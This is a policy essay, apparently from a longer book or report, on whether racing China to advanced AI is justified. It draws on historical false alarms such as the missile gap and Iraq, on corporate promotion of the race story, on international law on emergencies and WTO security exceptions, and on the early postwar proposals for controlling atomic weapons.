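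In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of one of those physicists, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Its scientists had not yet built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The Manhattan Project's military leaders wanted more proof, which they got when Allied troops captured the laboratories and the scientists in the spring of 1945.

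The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he thought the project no longer had a purpose, and he was apparently the only scientist who left for that reason. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer it was good that the United States would not have to use its bomb. The officer answered that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

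The war against Japan provided another reason to finish the bomb, but many of the scientists had started work because they feared an enemy bomb, and nobody in Washington feared a Japanese one. Once a government has hired tens of thousands of people and built the factories, evidence that its rival is not building the same weapon may not be enough to stop the work. Advocates of racing to AI dominance who say they would slow down if China turned out not to be racing should expect the same difficulty.

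### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force displayed new long-range jet bombers and apparently flew some of them past the crowd twice. American intelligence then forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960, but it built fewer than 200. By 1960, U-2 spy flights had shown that there was no bomber gap. The US Air Force had meanwhile expanded its own bomber fleet, which peaked at more than 2,500.

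By then Americans were worrying about missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *National Intelligence Estimate*, written in about 1960 and since published by the US State Department, described three possible Soviet missile programmes. The fastest would have let the Soviets severely damage most American bomber bases in a first salvo by about mid-1961.

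US agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, the Air Force forecast 200 on launchers by mid-1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force forecast 700 for mid-1963. In early September 1961, a memo in the US State Department archive called the official figure of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a new national estimate, cut that figure to between 10 and 25. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union deployed a total of four first-generation R-7 missiles at Plesetsk, its main base for them.

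| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers, mid to late 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 |
| Official estimate before September 1961 | 50–100 |
| Official estimate, late September 1961 | 10–25 |
| R-7 missiles deployed at Plesetsk | 4 |

Even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high. The order of the forecasts also fits Snyder's argument. The Air Force, which would receive most of the money for new bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. Each service could have honestly interpreted ambiguous evidence as showing what it expected.

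Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made matters worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Years later he admitted that the R-7 missile had been only a "symbolic counterthreat". A weak state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack, and hawks in the rival state are then glad to believe the exaggeration.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates of Soviet missile strength reasonable but wrong, and says that two administrations struggled to make policy in response to them. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 election, which he narrowly won. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviet Union was not ahead, and the White House disowned the remark. Satellite photographs soon confirmed that he was right, but by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand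 ICBMs. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false alarm helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted beyond the Cold War. Many historians also think that American superiority was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, which would mean that the false alarm contributed to that crisis.

### Iraq in 2003

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the Bush administration said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

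Many foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had chemical weapons, partly because Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years. The nuclear claim had much less support. Most American agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but experts at the Department of Energy, who knew most about enrichment, thought they were for ordinary rockets. The public version of the American government's estimate left out many of its caveats, and reportedly only a handful of senators read the full classified text before voting to authorise the war.

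International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 their nuclear chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Information that could have corrected the nuclear claim was therefore public before the war, just as Goudsmit's findings had been available to the government before the first atomic test, but the policy did not change in either case.

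### Threats that governments underrated

Governments have also underrated rivals, and people remember famous false alarms, so these cases don't show that alarms about rivals are usually false.

In 1949 the CIA thought that mid-1950 was the earliest the Soviet Union could test an atomic bomb and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had suggested it might take up to 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later the CIA repeated its forecast of 1953 in a report, not yet knowing that others in the government had detected the test from air samples over the Pacific. Spies in the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviets. Some American scientists had correctly predicted that the Soviets would need only about four or five years.

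The National Security Archive (2020) says that American intelligence missed almost every important Soviet missile breakthrough of the 1950s, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, disagree about Sputnik, because two national estimates had discussed when the Soviets could launch a satellite and an aide remembered President Eisenhower saying he had been worrying about one for at least three years. If they are right, the government, unlike the public, had been warned about Sputnik.

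Iraq is another example of an exaggerated threat. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger nuclear programme than American intelligence had known about, and the embarrassed analysts did not want to miss one again. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when critics accused the CIA of chronically underestimating Soviet forces. In 1976 its director let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, review the evidence. Their conclusions were more alarming than the CIA's, and many turned out to be wrong.

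In the Soviet cases, Americans tended to underestimate how soon their rival would master a new technology and overestimate how much of it the rival would then build. These few cases don't establish a rule, but the distinction is useful for thinking about China. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do much the same. China was therefore not years behind, but copying a breakthrough quickly does not mean it can build enough computing power to overtake the United States.

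### Companies and the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the AI race story. His 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", examines the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025, he and Kristy Loke had argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI was between American companies.

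In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh published a paper with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on how technology companies promoted the story of an AI race. Liu's Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based largely on the paper, gives many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Scale AI, whose chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

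Companies also cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

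Companies cite the same threat to support opposite policies. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic says America wins by withholding them from Chinese labs, which compete with Anthropic. Each company recommends what suits its business, much as the Air Force, Army and Navy each produced a missile count that suited its budget.

This is good evidence that companies exaggerate the threat, but it does not show that they invented it. Liu traces the Biden administration's export controls partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and was not selling chips. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that the framing comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a national security issue. Both sides also have financial ties. Several of the research centres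 behind the export controls received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's worry about AI is genuine, but objects that everything in his September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's claim about China may still be right, though Bauschard finds it more asserted than demonstrated.

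Few people in Washington can check such claims. A guest on the podcast Computer Says Maybe blames a shortage of independent AI experts, combined with a shortage of people who know China at first hand. In 1960 hardly anyone outside the government could count Soviet missiles either, but the government at least had photographs, which can't show whether a country intends to build superintelligence.

### What China is trying to do

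China wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its government published a plan to become a world leader by 2030, and its five-year plan released in March 2026 says that China will explore ways to develop general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a 1 trillion yuan investment announced by the Bank of China, and a report that the government had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States.

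The Chinese government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and public services, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was near, and saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Liu adds that the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious national effort would require. Many prominent Chinese scientists think that AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so they doubt that making language models larger will produce it.

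American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Liu compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. The gap partly reflects American export controls and a shortage of capital, so it is better evidence of China's capabilities than of its intentions.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in an official magazine. In Cowhig's translation (*PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He quotes Xi's instruction to keep the initiative in developing and governing it, and wants to mobilise resources nationwide. An American who believes in the race could cite all of this as evidence, but Chen also calls for an emphasis on practical applications and treats security as a basic requirement.

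Most of the essay is about threats to China. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen warned that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours, that foreign intelligence agencies were using it to collect secrets, and that some countries could now use it for sophisticated cyberattacks. He complained about restrictions on technology exports and said China opposed "hegemonism". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he did not mention human extinction. His chief worry was that AI could damage social stability.

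Chen runs an intelligence ministry, so he too has an interest in making threats look serious, and his essay deserves as much skepticism as a Pentagon contractor's testimony. Still, it fits the argument in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control. That need could give the party a reason not to build a system it cannot command, but also a reason not to let a hostile power build one first.

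### How much of step 2 the evidence supports

Step 2 could hold even if China is not racing now. Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, the state could take over their work, and a government that only wanted better factories might end up with something much more powerful. The Manhattan Project was secret, so the lack of a visible Chinese project isn't conclusive, although vast data centres are harder to hide than a laboratory in the desert. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025, and Chinese leaders may have changed their minds since. "Fiction" is therefore a fair word for the claim that China is already committed to seeking a decisive advantage, but too strong for the possibility that it will seek one.

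China's ability to get there first is also doubtful. Most estimates put its best models a few months behind, and it trails by much more in computing power. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in a 2026 talk that there are several AI races and that China is level or ahead in some of them. A lead in robots or in the use of AI by ordinary businesses would be valuable, but it is not the decisive advantage that step 2 describes.

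On present evidence, the most likely danger is that China follows closely behind the United States. The Lowy Institute expects that if American labs achieved superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably be well placed to do the same soon afterwards. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), this is because researchers publish their methods, change jobs and learn from rivals' products that an approach works. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges in which three Chinese companies used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to learn from its models. A faster American programme therefore also speeds up the Chinese one.

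Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in some technologies last, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also concede that self-improving AI could make a lead in models last, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow its growth. If they are wrong, a copied model might be out of date by the time the rival could run it. But this would help whichever country was ahead, which at the end of 2026 was the United States.

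Assuming the worst about China can mean cutting safety tests, which endangers everyone whether or not the assumption is true. Overestimating Soviet missiles, by contrast, mainly cost money at first. An advocate may answer that it is still safer to assume the worst because underrating China could be fatal. This is a serious argument when the precaution is harmless, but cutting safety tests is not. In the invented figures used earlier, with domination at 60, a country did better by racing only if its rival was racing too, so wrongly believing that the rival was racing would make a harmful policy look like the lesser evil.

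An exaggerated threat could also be self-fulfilling. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the contributors to a Cambridge collection of essays share this worry. There are already signs of this in China. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

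## Who decides that an emergency exists

A government can judge a threat correctly and still be the wrong body to decide what it justifies. In a self-judged emergency, the state that claims an exemption from a rule also decides whether the emergency exists. The racing argument usually works this way, with American officials deciding both how dangerous a Chinese lead would be and which risks that danger justifies.

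Suppose that ignoring a real emergency would do 100 units of harm to a state, and that acting on a false one would also do 100 units of harm, 90 of them to other countries. An impartial judge would let the state act if the chance that the emergency was real was above 50 percent. But a state that counts only its own losses compares 100 with 10, so it will act whenever that chance is above about 9 percent. It does this even when it estimates the chance correctly, so better intelligence would not change its decision. The errors and exaggerations common in arms races make the problem worse.

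### Schmitt and his critics

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, thought that no rule could settle who decides that an emergency exists. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", which McCormick (2009), in *Emergency Powers*, calls perhaps the most famous sentence in German political theory. Current Affairs' *The Politics of Emergencies* explains that Schmitt believed no procedure can govern an emergency, and that ordinary law lasts only as long as the sovereign chooses not to suspend it.

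Schmitt is partly right. No legislature can list every emergency in advance, so somebody has to recognise a new one. If a court has the last word, Schmitt can say that the court is now the sovereign and that its judgement is just as unchecked.

Liberals answer that somebody must decide, but that the same person need not declare the emergency, use the emergency powers and extend them. In the Roman republic, a consul named the dictator, who normally served for six months at most. John Locke allowed rulers to act for the public good without legal authority, but left the people to judge whether they had abused that power. The National Interest's *Carl Schmitt's War on Liberalism* points out that in early modern social contract theory, even a sovereign people may not violate natural law. Schmitt dropped such limits and so turned popular sovereignty into an argument for dictatorship.

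Germany's Weimar constitution shows that a check on emergency powers does little if the person it restrains can remove it. The constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and let parliament demand their repeal. When parliament did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued a new version of the decree.

Scheuerman (2000), a severe critic of Schmitt, credits him in *The Economic State of Emergency* with noticing, as early as 1931, that liberal democracies tended to treat economic crises like military attacks to justify emergency powers. Those with the power to declare emergencies can also overlook them. Current Affairs gives the example of the Irish famine, when the British parliament mostly refused relief because its members did not experience the famine as an emergency. A government could likewise declare an emergency over China's AI but not over the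 danger of losing control of its own AI.

### Self-defence, necessity and survival

In December 1837 British forces burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada, and sent it over Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use this test to judge whether a state may attack before its enemy does.

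The Caroline test puts the burden of proof on the state that used force, but it does not establish who decides whether that state has met it. According to Lawfare, the British and American governments agreed on the law but agreed to disagree on the facts. Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020) notes that people have since used the test both to condemn Germany's invasion of Norway and to defend expansive claims in the War on Terror.

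At Nuremberg, the defence argued that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to invade Norway. The judges answered that a claim of self-defence must ultimately be open to investigation if international law is ever to be enforced. They were able to rule on Germany's claim because Germany had lost the war. The philosopher Jean Bethke Elshtain later defended the invasion of Iraq on the ground that states remain judges of their own cause even after joining the United Nations. Rigstad's 2015 review of *The Ethics of Preventive War* objects that this view makes it hard to see how any war could be illegal.

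A state that breaks some other obligation can plead necessity. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001:

- The act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
- It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community.
- The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
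- The state has not contributed to the situation.

The plea of necessity can never excuse aggression. The International Court of Justice applied similar conditions in 1997, after Hungary cited environmental dangers to justify abandoning dams it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The court ruled against Hungary and held that a state is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. It added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to come.

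Much of an AI race breaks no treaty, so a state would need this plea mainly for acts such as sabotage. The court's view of imminence would help the state a little, since the danger may be years away, but a Chinese victory is far from certain. A government that has spent years urging everyone to race would also have trouble with the last condition.

In 1996 the same court considered whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. It found that using them would generally violate the law of war, but could not decide about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and it passed on the president's casting vote. This is about as close as international law has come to Walzer's exception, but the court did not grant the exception or say who would decide that a state's survival was at stake.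 It also held unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. Anyone who cites the opinion in favour of an AI race should accept a similar duty to negotiate.

### The Russian transit case

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in situations involving nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, or "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2016 Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Russia was restricting the passage of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security, and that the WTO's panel could therefore only record that it had invoked the exception. The Office of the United States Trade Representative took the same position in a letter to the panel (USTR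 (2017)), although the United States was imposing sanctions on Russia.

The panel disagreed in April 2019. Its report, reprinted at length in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), divides the decision between the state and the panel.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith |
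| Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, by a lenient standard |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state |

The panel held that political or economic quarrels are not enough to count as an emergency. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain which interests are in danger. Invoking security is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny".

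Russia still won, because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and the restrictions could plausibly have been a response to it. Russia did not have to reveal any secrets. It described the emergency as a "hypothetical question" and pointed to a Ukrainian report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east.

The United States objected that the words "which it considers" cover the whole exception, including whether an emergency exists. It also complained that the panel had argued Russia's case on Russia's behalf. The panel admitted that the text can be read as the United States reads it, but that reading would give the list of three situations no effect. An American delegate had also told the negotiators in 1947 that an exception for anything a country called security "would permit anything under the sun".

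In 2020, a second panel ruled on Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster. Saudi Arabia argued that its decision to cut all ties with Qatar was the "ultimate State expression" of an emergency. Japan called this argument circular. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, but not that refusing to prosecute a pirate television service helped protect Saudi Arabia from it. Japan's objection would also apply to a government that cited its own emergency measures on AI as proof of an AI emergency.

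### Steel and chips

The Trump administration put tariffs on foreign steel in the name of national security, and the United States told a WTO panel that the world's oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations. The panel rejected this argument in 2022, according to Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*. *United States–Origin Marking Requirement* reports that a separate panel found the United States had not shown an emergency in Hong Kong that would excuse its labelling rules for goods made there. The steel case illustrates the habit Schmitt noticed, and it shows why whoever claims an emergency should not have the final say on whether one exists.

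But the rulings changed little. The Biden administration kept the tariffs and said it would not "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" (USTR (2022)). It appealed in January 2023. The WTO's Appellate Body had no judges to hear the case, so the appeal blocked China from seeking compensation, as The Vibes' *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs* (2023) explains. The United States has refused for years to let other members fill the vacancies. It refused for the 100th time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

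A dispute over AI chips could raise the same question. In December 2022 China complained to the WTO that American export controls on chips were a disguised way of preserving a technological lead. The United States replied that national security was "not susceptible to review". No panel has heard the case, which Jaffe (2026) considers a surprisingly close call in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. Jaffe also describes a precedent from 1949, when Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences and lost by 17 votes to 1. The United States can cite this result to support its controls, but other governments decided that case by voting on the American claim.

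Under the reasoning of the Russian transit case, the United States' best argument is probably that advanced chips supply China's armed forces, since the treaty mentions military supplies. Arguing that it needed to win a race would be weaker, because the panel warned against relabelling trade interests as security interests. Officials who call for global technological dominance give China evidence that the United States is doing this.

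In March 2026 the United States proposed in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* that each member decide for itself whether an emergency exists, and that a panel only note the claim. It argued that litigation is futile because no country will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. The claimant may well keep its measure, but other countries can use a ruling to judge whether the claim deserves their support.

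*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) describes a more generous American offer from December 2024. Under that plan, nobody would rule on the emergency, but a country harmed by a security measure could still seek "rebalancing", for example by withdrawing trade benefits of its own. The state claiming an emergency would still make the decision, but it would have to compensate for some of the harm it does to others. If the state in the opening example had to compensate for the full 90, it would act only above 50 percent, as an impartial judge would. The WTO's members had agreed on no reforms by October 2026, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

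### Making claimants answer for their claims

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a fuller system for preventive war in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). Before using force, a state would present its evidence to the UN Security Council and sign a contract with a diverse group of states, agreeing that an impartial body would review the facts afterwards. The state would face penalties if its claims proved false or its force disproportionate, and so would states that had blocked a justified action. If the Council refused permission, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

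This goes well beyond the UN Charter. Article 51 requires a state that uses force in self-defence to tell the Security Council immediately, but the state reports on itself and nothing happens if its report is poor. Buchanan and Keohane wrote soon after the invasion of Iraq, when the United States had still not found the weapons it had gone to war over.

Their scheme would directly cover sabotage of an AI project, and a similar procedure could apply to a government that wanted to race without the usual safety tests. The first difficulty would be secrecy, because evidence that China was about to gain a decisive advantage would probably come from spies, and the United States could hardly show it to a council on which China sits. But it could show the evidence to a few experts whom several countries trusted, and deposit a sealed copy so that it could not change its account later. It could also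 publish satellite photographs and estimates of chip supplies. Other states would have reason to doubt a claim if the evidence was withheld, though this would not prove the claim false, since some evidence would be too sensitive to share even in these ways.

Lack of time is a better reason to skip a prior hearing for some acts than for others. Cook (2010) remarks in *Preemption*, a review of essays on preventive force, that international institutions are slow and inconsistent. If a rival's AI were improving by the day, a government might have to disable a data centre first and justify the act afterwards, within a week. But data centres and chip factories take many months or years to build, so a decision to race leaves plenty of time for a hearing.

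The hardest problem is holding powerful states to the review, since the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions. Buchanan and Keohane suggest treating votes on the review as procedural, which would exempt them from the veto. They would also have a state place assets in escrow, so that others could collect if it refused to pay. The deposit would have to be large. If reviewers caught only half of all false claims, the state in the opening example would need to risk losing 180 instead of 90 before it was as careful as an impartial judge. The coalition of democracies is less convincing for AI, since many of its members would be American allies that depend on American models, and China would see their approval of an American claim as biased.

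Reviewers would also struggle to tell who had been right. If the United States raced and China never dominated anyone, advocates would say the race had worked and critics would say it had been unnecessary. Anyone who claims an emergency should therefore make specific predictions beforehand that reviewers could check, such as how many chips a Chinese project has or what its model can do.

Even a perfect review afterwards could come too late, because a state that had won a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any penalty, and a race that ended in a loss of control might leave nobody to impose one. The hearing beforehand therefore matters much more for AI than in Buchanan and Keohane's original case.

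### Checks at home

A government's own institutions can act faster and see more secrets than an international body. But in the United States, the president can keep a national emergency from lapsing after a year by renewing it without a vote. Presidents are still renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president may veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution.

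Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension lasts at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 percent of the Assembly's members. Any competent court may rule on whether the declaration was valid.

Some American powers have a similar sunset clause, which ends them on a fixed date unless the legislature acts. A 1974 law limits emergency import surcharges to 150 days unless Congress extends them. WTO (2026) reports that the latest one, a 10 percent surcharge, ended on 24 July. A permission to skip safety tests could expire too, so the government would have to show every few months that the danger still existed. An expiry date would not help with acts that nobody can reverse, such as a strike on a foreign laboratory, so legislators would have to vote before any such act.

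American courts are more willing to decide what an emergency law permits than whether an emergency exists. The Supreme Court has ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs does not authorise tariffs. But the same law allowed him to end a duty exemption for cheap parcels, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual judicial review. Judges can handle secret evidence, as they do when they approve surveillance of suspected spies, but in those hearings they normally hear only the government's side.

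Legislators and judges would need technical help to assess a claim about AI. Independent evaluators could test whether American models were safe enough for development to speed up, and examine the evidence about Chinese models. They would need to report directly to Congress, and neither the government nor the companies should be able to fire them for unwelcome findings. Congress would find a direct report harder to overlook than the doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes, which only a handful of senators reportedly read.

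Domestic checks can catch mistakes and stop a president from inventing an emergency for personal advantage, but they do less to prevent harm to foreigners. If Congress counts only American losses, it will use the same 9 percent threshold as the president, even if its members are honest and their evidence is good.

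## What the United States did with its atomic monopoly

A state that won a decisive strategic advantage could ignore courts and rivals, so other countries would have to rely on it to limit itself. The nearest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, which began with the first test explosion in July 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. According to the Modern War Institute, experts and officials regularly compare this period with the possible arrival of superintelligence.

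A state in this position plausibly has four duties. It should tell other governments about the technology, because they can't protect their people from a danger they don't know about. It should offer to share control while it still has an advantage to give up, since giving up a monopoly that is about to end anyway is no concession. It should accept the limits it asks of others. And it should not use the monopoly for conquest. If Germany had built the bomb first, Americans would have thought Germany owed them all four, which counts against the realist view that a government owes such things only to its own citizens.

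### Telling other governments

Before the atomic bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating international control, which he thought was the only way to avoid an arms race. He did not work out how inspections would operate or what would happen to existing bombs. He met Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021). Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but the president mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

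In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret report on how to reveal the bomb, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years and to draw level in eight to ten. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then offer to renounce the weapon if others joined in supervising it. They thought a country that built such a weapon in secret and suddenly used it on a city would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished.

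They also wrote that if an agreement was unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the race sooner. Their case for disclosing the bomb therefore depended partly on the chance of controlling it. That seems right, since announcing the bomb without offering to control it would have been little more than a threat.

The government did not hold a demonstration. On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Two weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

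On 12 August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how scientists had made the bomb. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost and partly to define what people could safely discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The world therefore learned much of the science, but only after the United States, whose only partners in the project were Britain and Canada, had decided how to use the weapon.

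### Stimson's proposal

In July 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted the Soviet Union to become freer before the United States shared anything about the bomb. By September he thought Soviet leaders would resent this demand so much that it would make an agreement less likely. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he proposed that the United States consult Britain and then approach Moscow directly. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three countries promised never to use one without the others' consent.

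Stimson admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and that the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner. He thought it mattered less whether they needed 4 years or 20 than whether they were willing partners once they had it. If the United States kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he expected the Soviets to grow more distrustful and work harder to build their own.

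Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson, told Truman he agreed completely with the memorandum. Zaidi and Dafoe are less impressed, because Stimson had given no thought to safeguards or penalties. This is a fair objection to the memorandum as a permanent settlement, and Franck and colleagues had already warned that no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures. But the offer had an advantage as a first step, because the United States would have stopped doing something only it could do, and so would have given up more than any other country.

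Stimson's most emphatic advice was to deal with Moscow directly, because he expected the Soviets to take little notice of a proposal from a large group of countries. Truman instead issued a joint declaration with Britain and Canada in November. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which eventually had 12 members.

### How international ownership would have worked

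The State Department needed a plan to put to the commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee that gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and another member was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

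They began with a problem of inspection. A uranium mine can supply power stations or bombs, and so can many of the plants that process the uranium. If countries owned these facilities and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to follow the material everywhere and guess at the owners' intentions. The consultants did not believe this could work. They proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments altogether and giving them to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would:

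- own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and do all the mining and refining
- build and run the plants that produce material suitable for bombs
- carry out all research on atomic explosives.

Countries could still run small research reactors, produce radioactive materials for medicine and eventually build power stations. They would need a licence and would lease their fuel from the Authority.

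Under this plan, any uranium mine that the Authority didn't run would be illegal, so inspectors who found one would not need to know what it was for. The Authority would also have better information than a police force, because it would employ the geologists who surveyed the deposits and the scientists who designed the reactors. It could choose designs that made theft easy to notice. The consultants also wanted it to study explosives, so that it would be the first to find out if a new discovery made a safe activity dangerous.

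They also planned for failure by having the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If a government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs, so no country would enter a new arms race far ahead. The plan therefore required less trust than it seems to, because a country that joined would not depend on everyone else's honesty for its survival.

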